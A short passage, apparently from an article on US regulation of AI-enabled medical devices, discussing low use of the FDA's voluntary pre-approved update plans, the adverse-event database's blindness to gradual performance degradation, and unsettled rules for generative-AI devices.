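These plans are voluntary, and the guidance is not binding. A study reported by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, found that most makers of AI-enabled devices did not use the plans between 2023 and 2025, and called this a "missed opportunity". The low use is partly due to timing, since the FDA issued its first final guidance on them only in December 2024.

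A plan approved in advance also can't ensure that anyone notices when an update is needed. Afdideh and colleagues point out that the FDA's database of adverse events doesn't capture gradual degradation, because it isn't a reportable event. Rules for devices based on generative AI are even less settled. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for advice on how to assess such devices before approval and monitor them afterwards.
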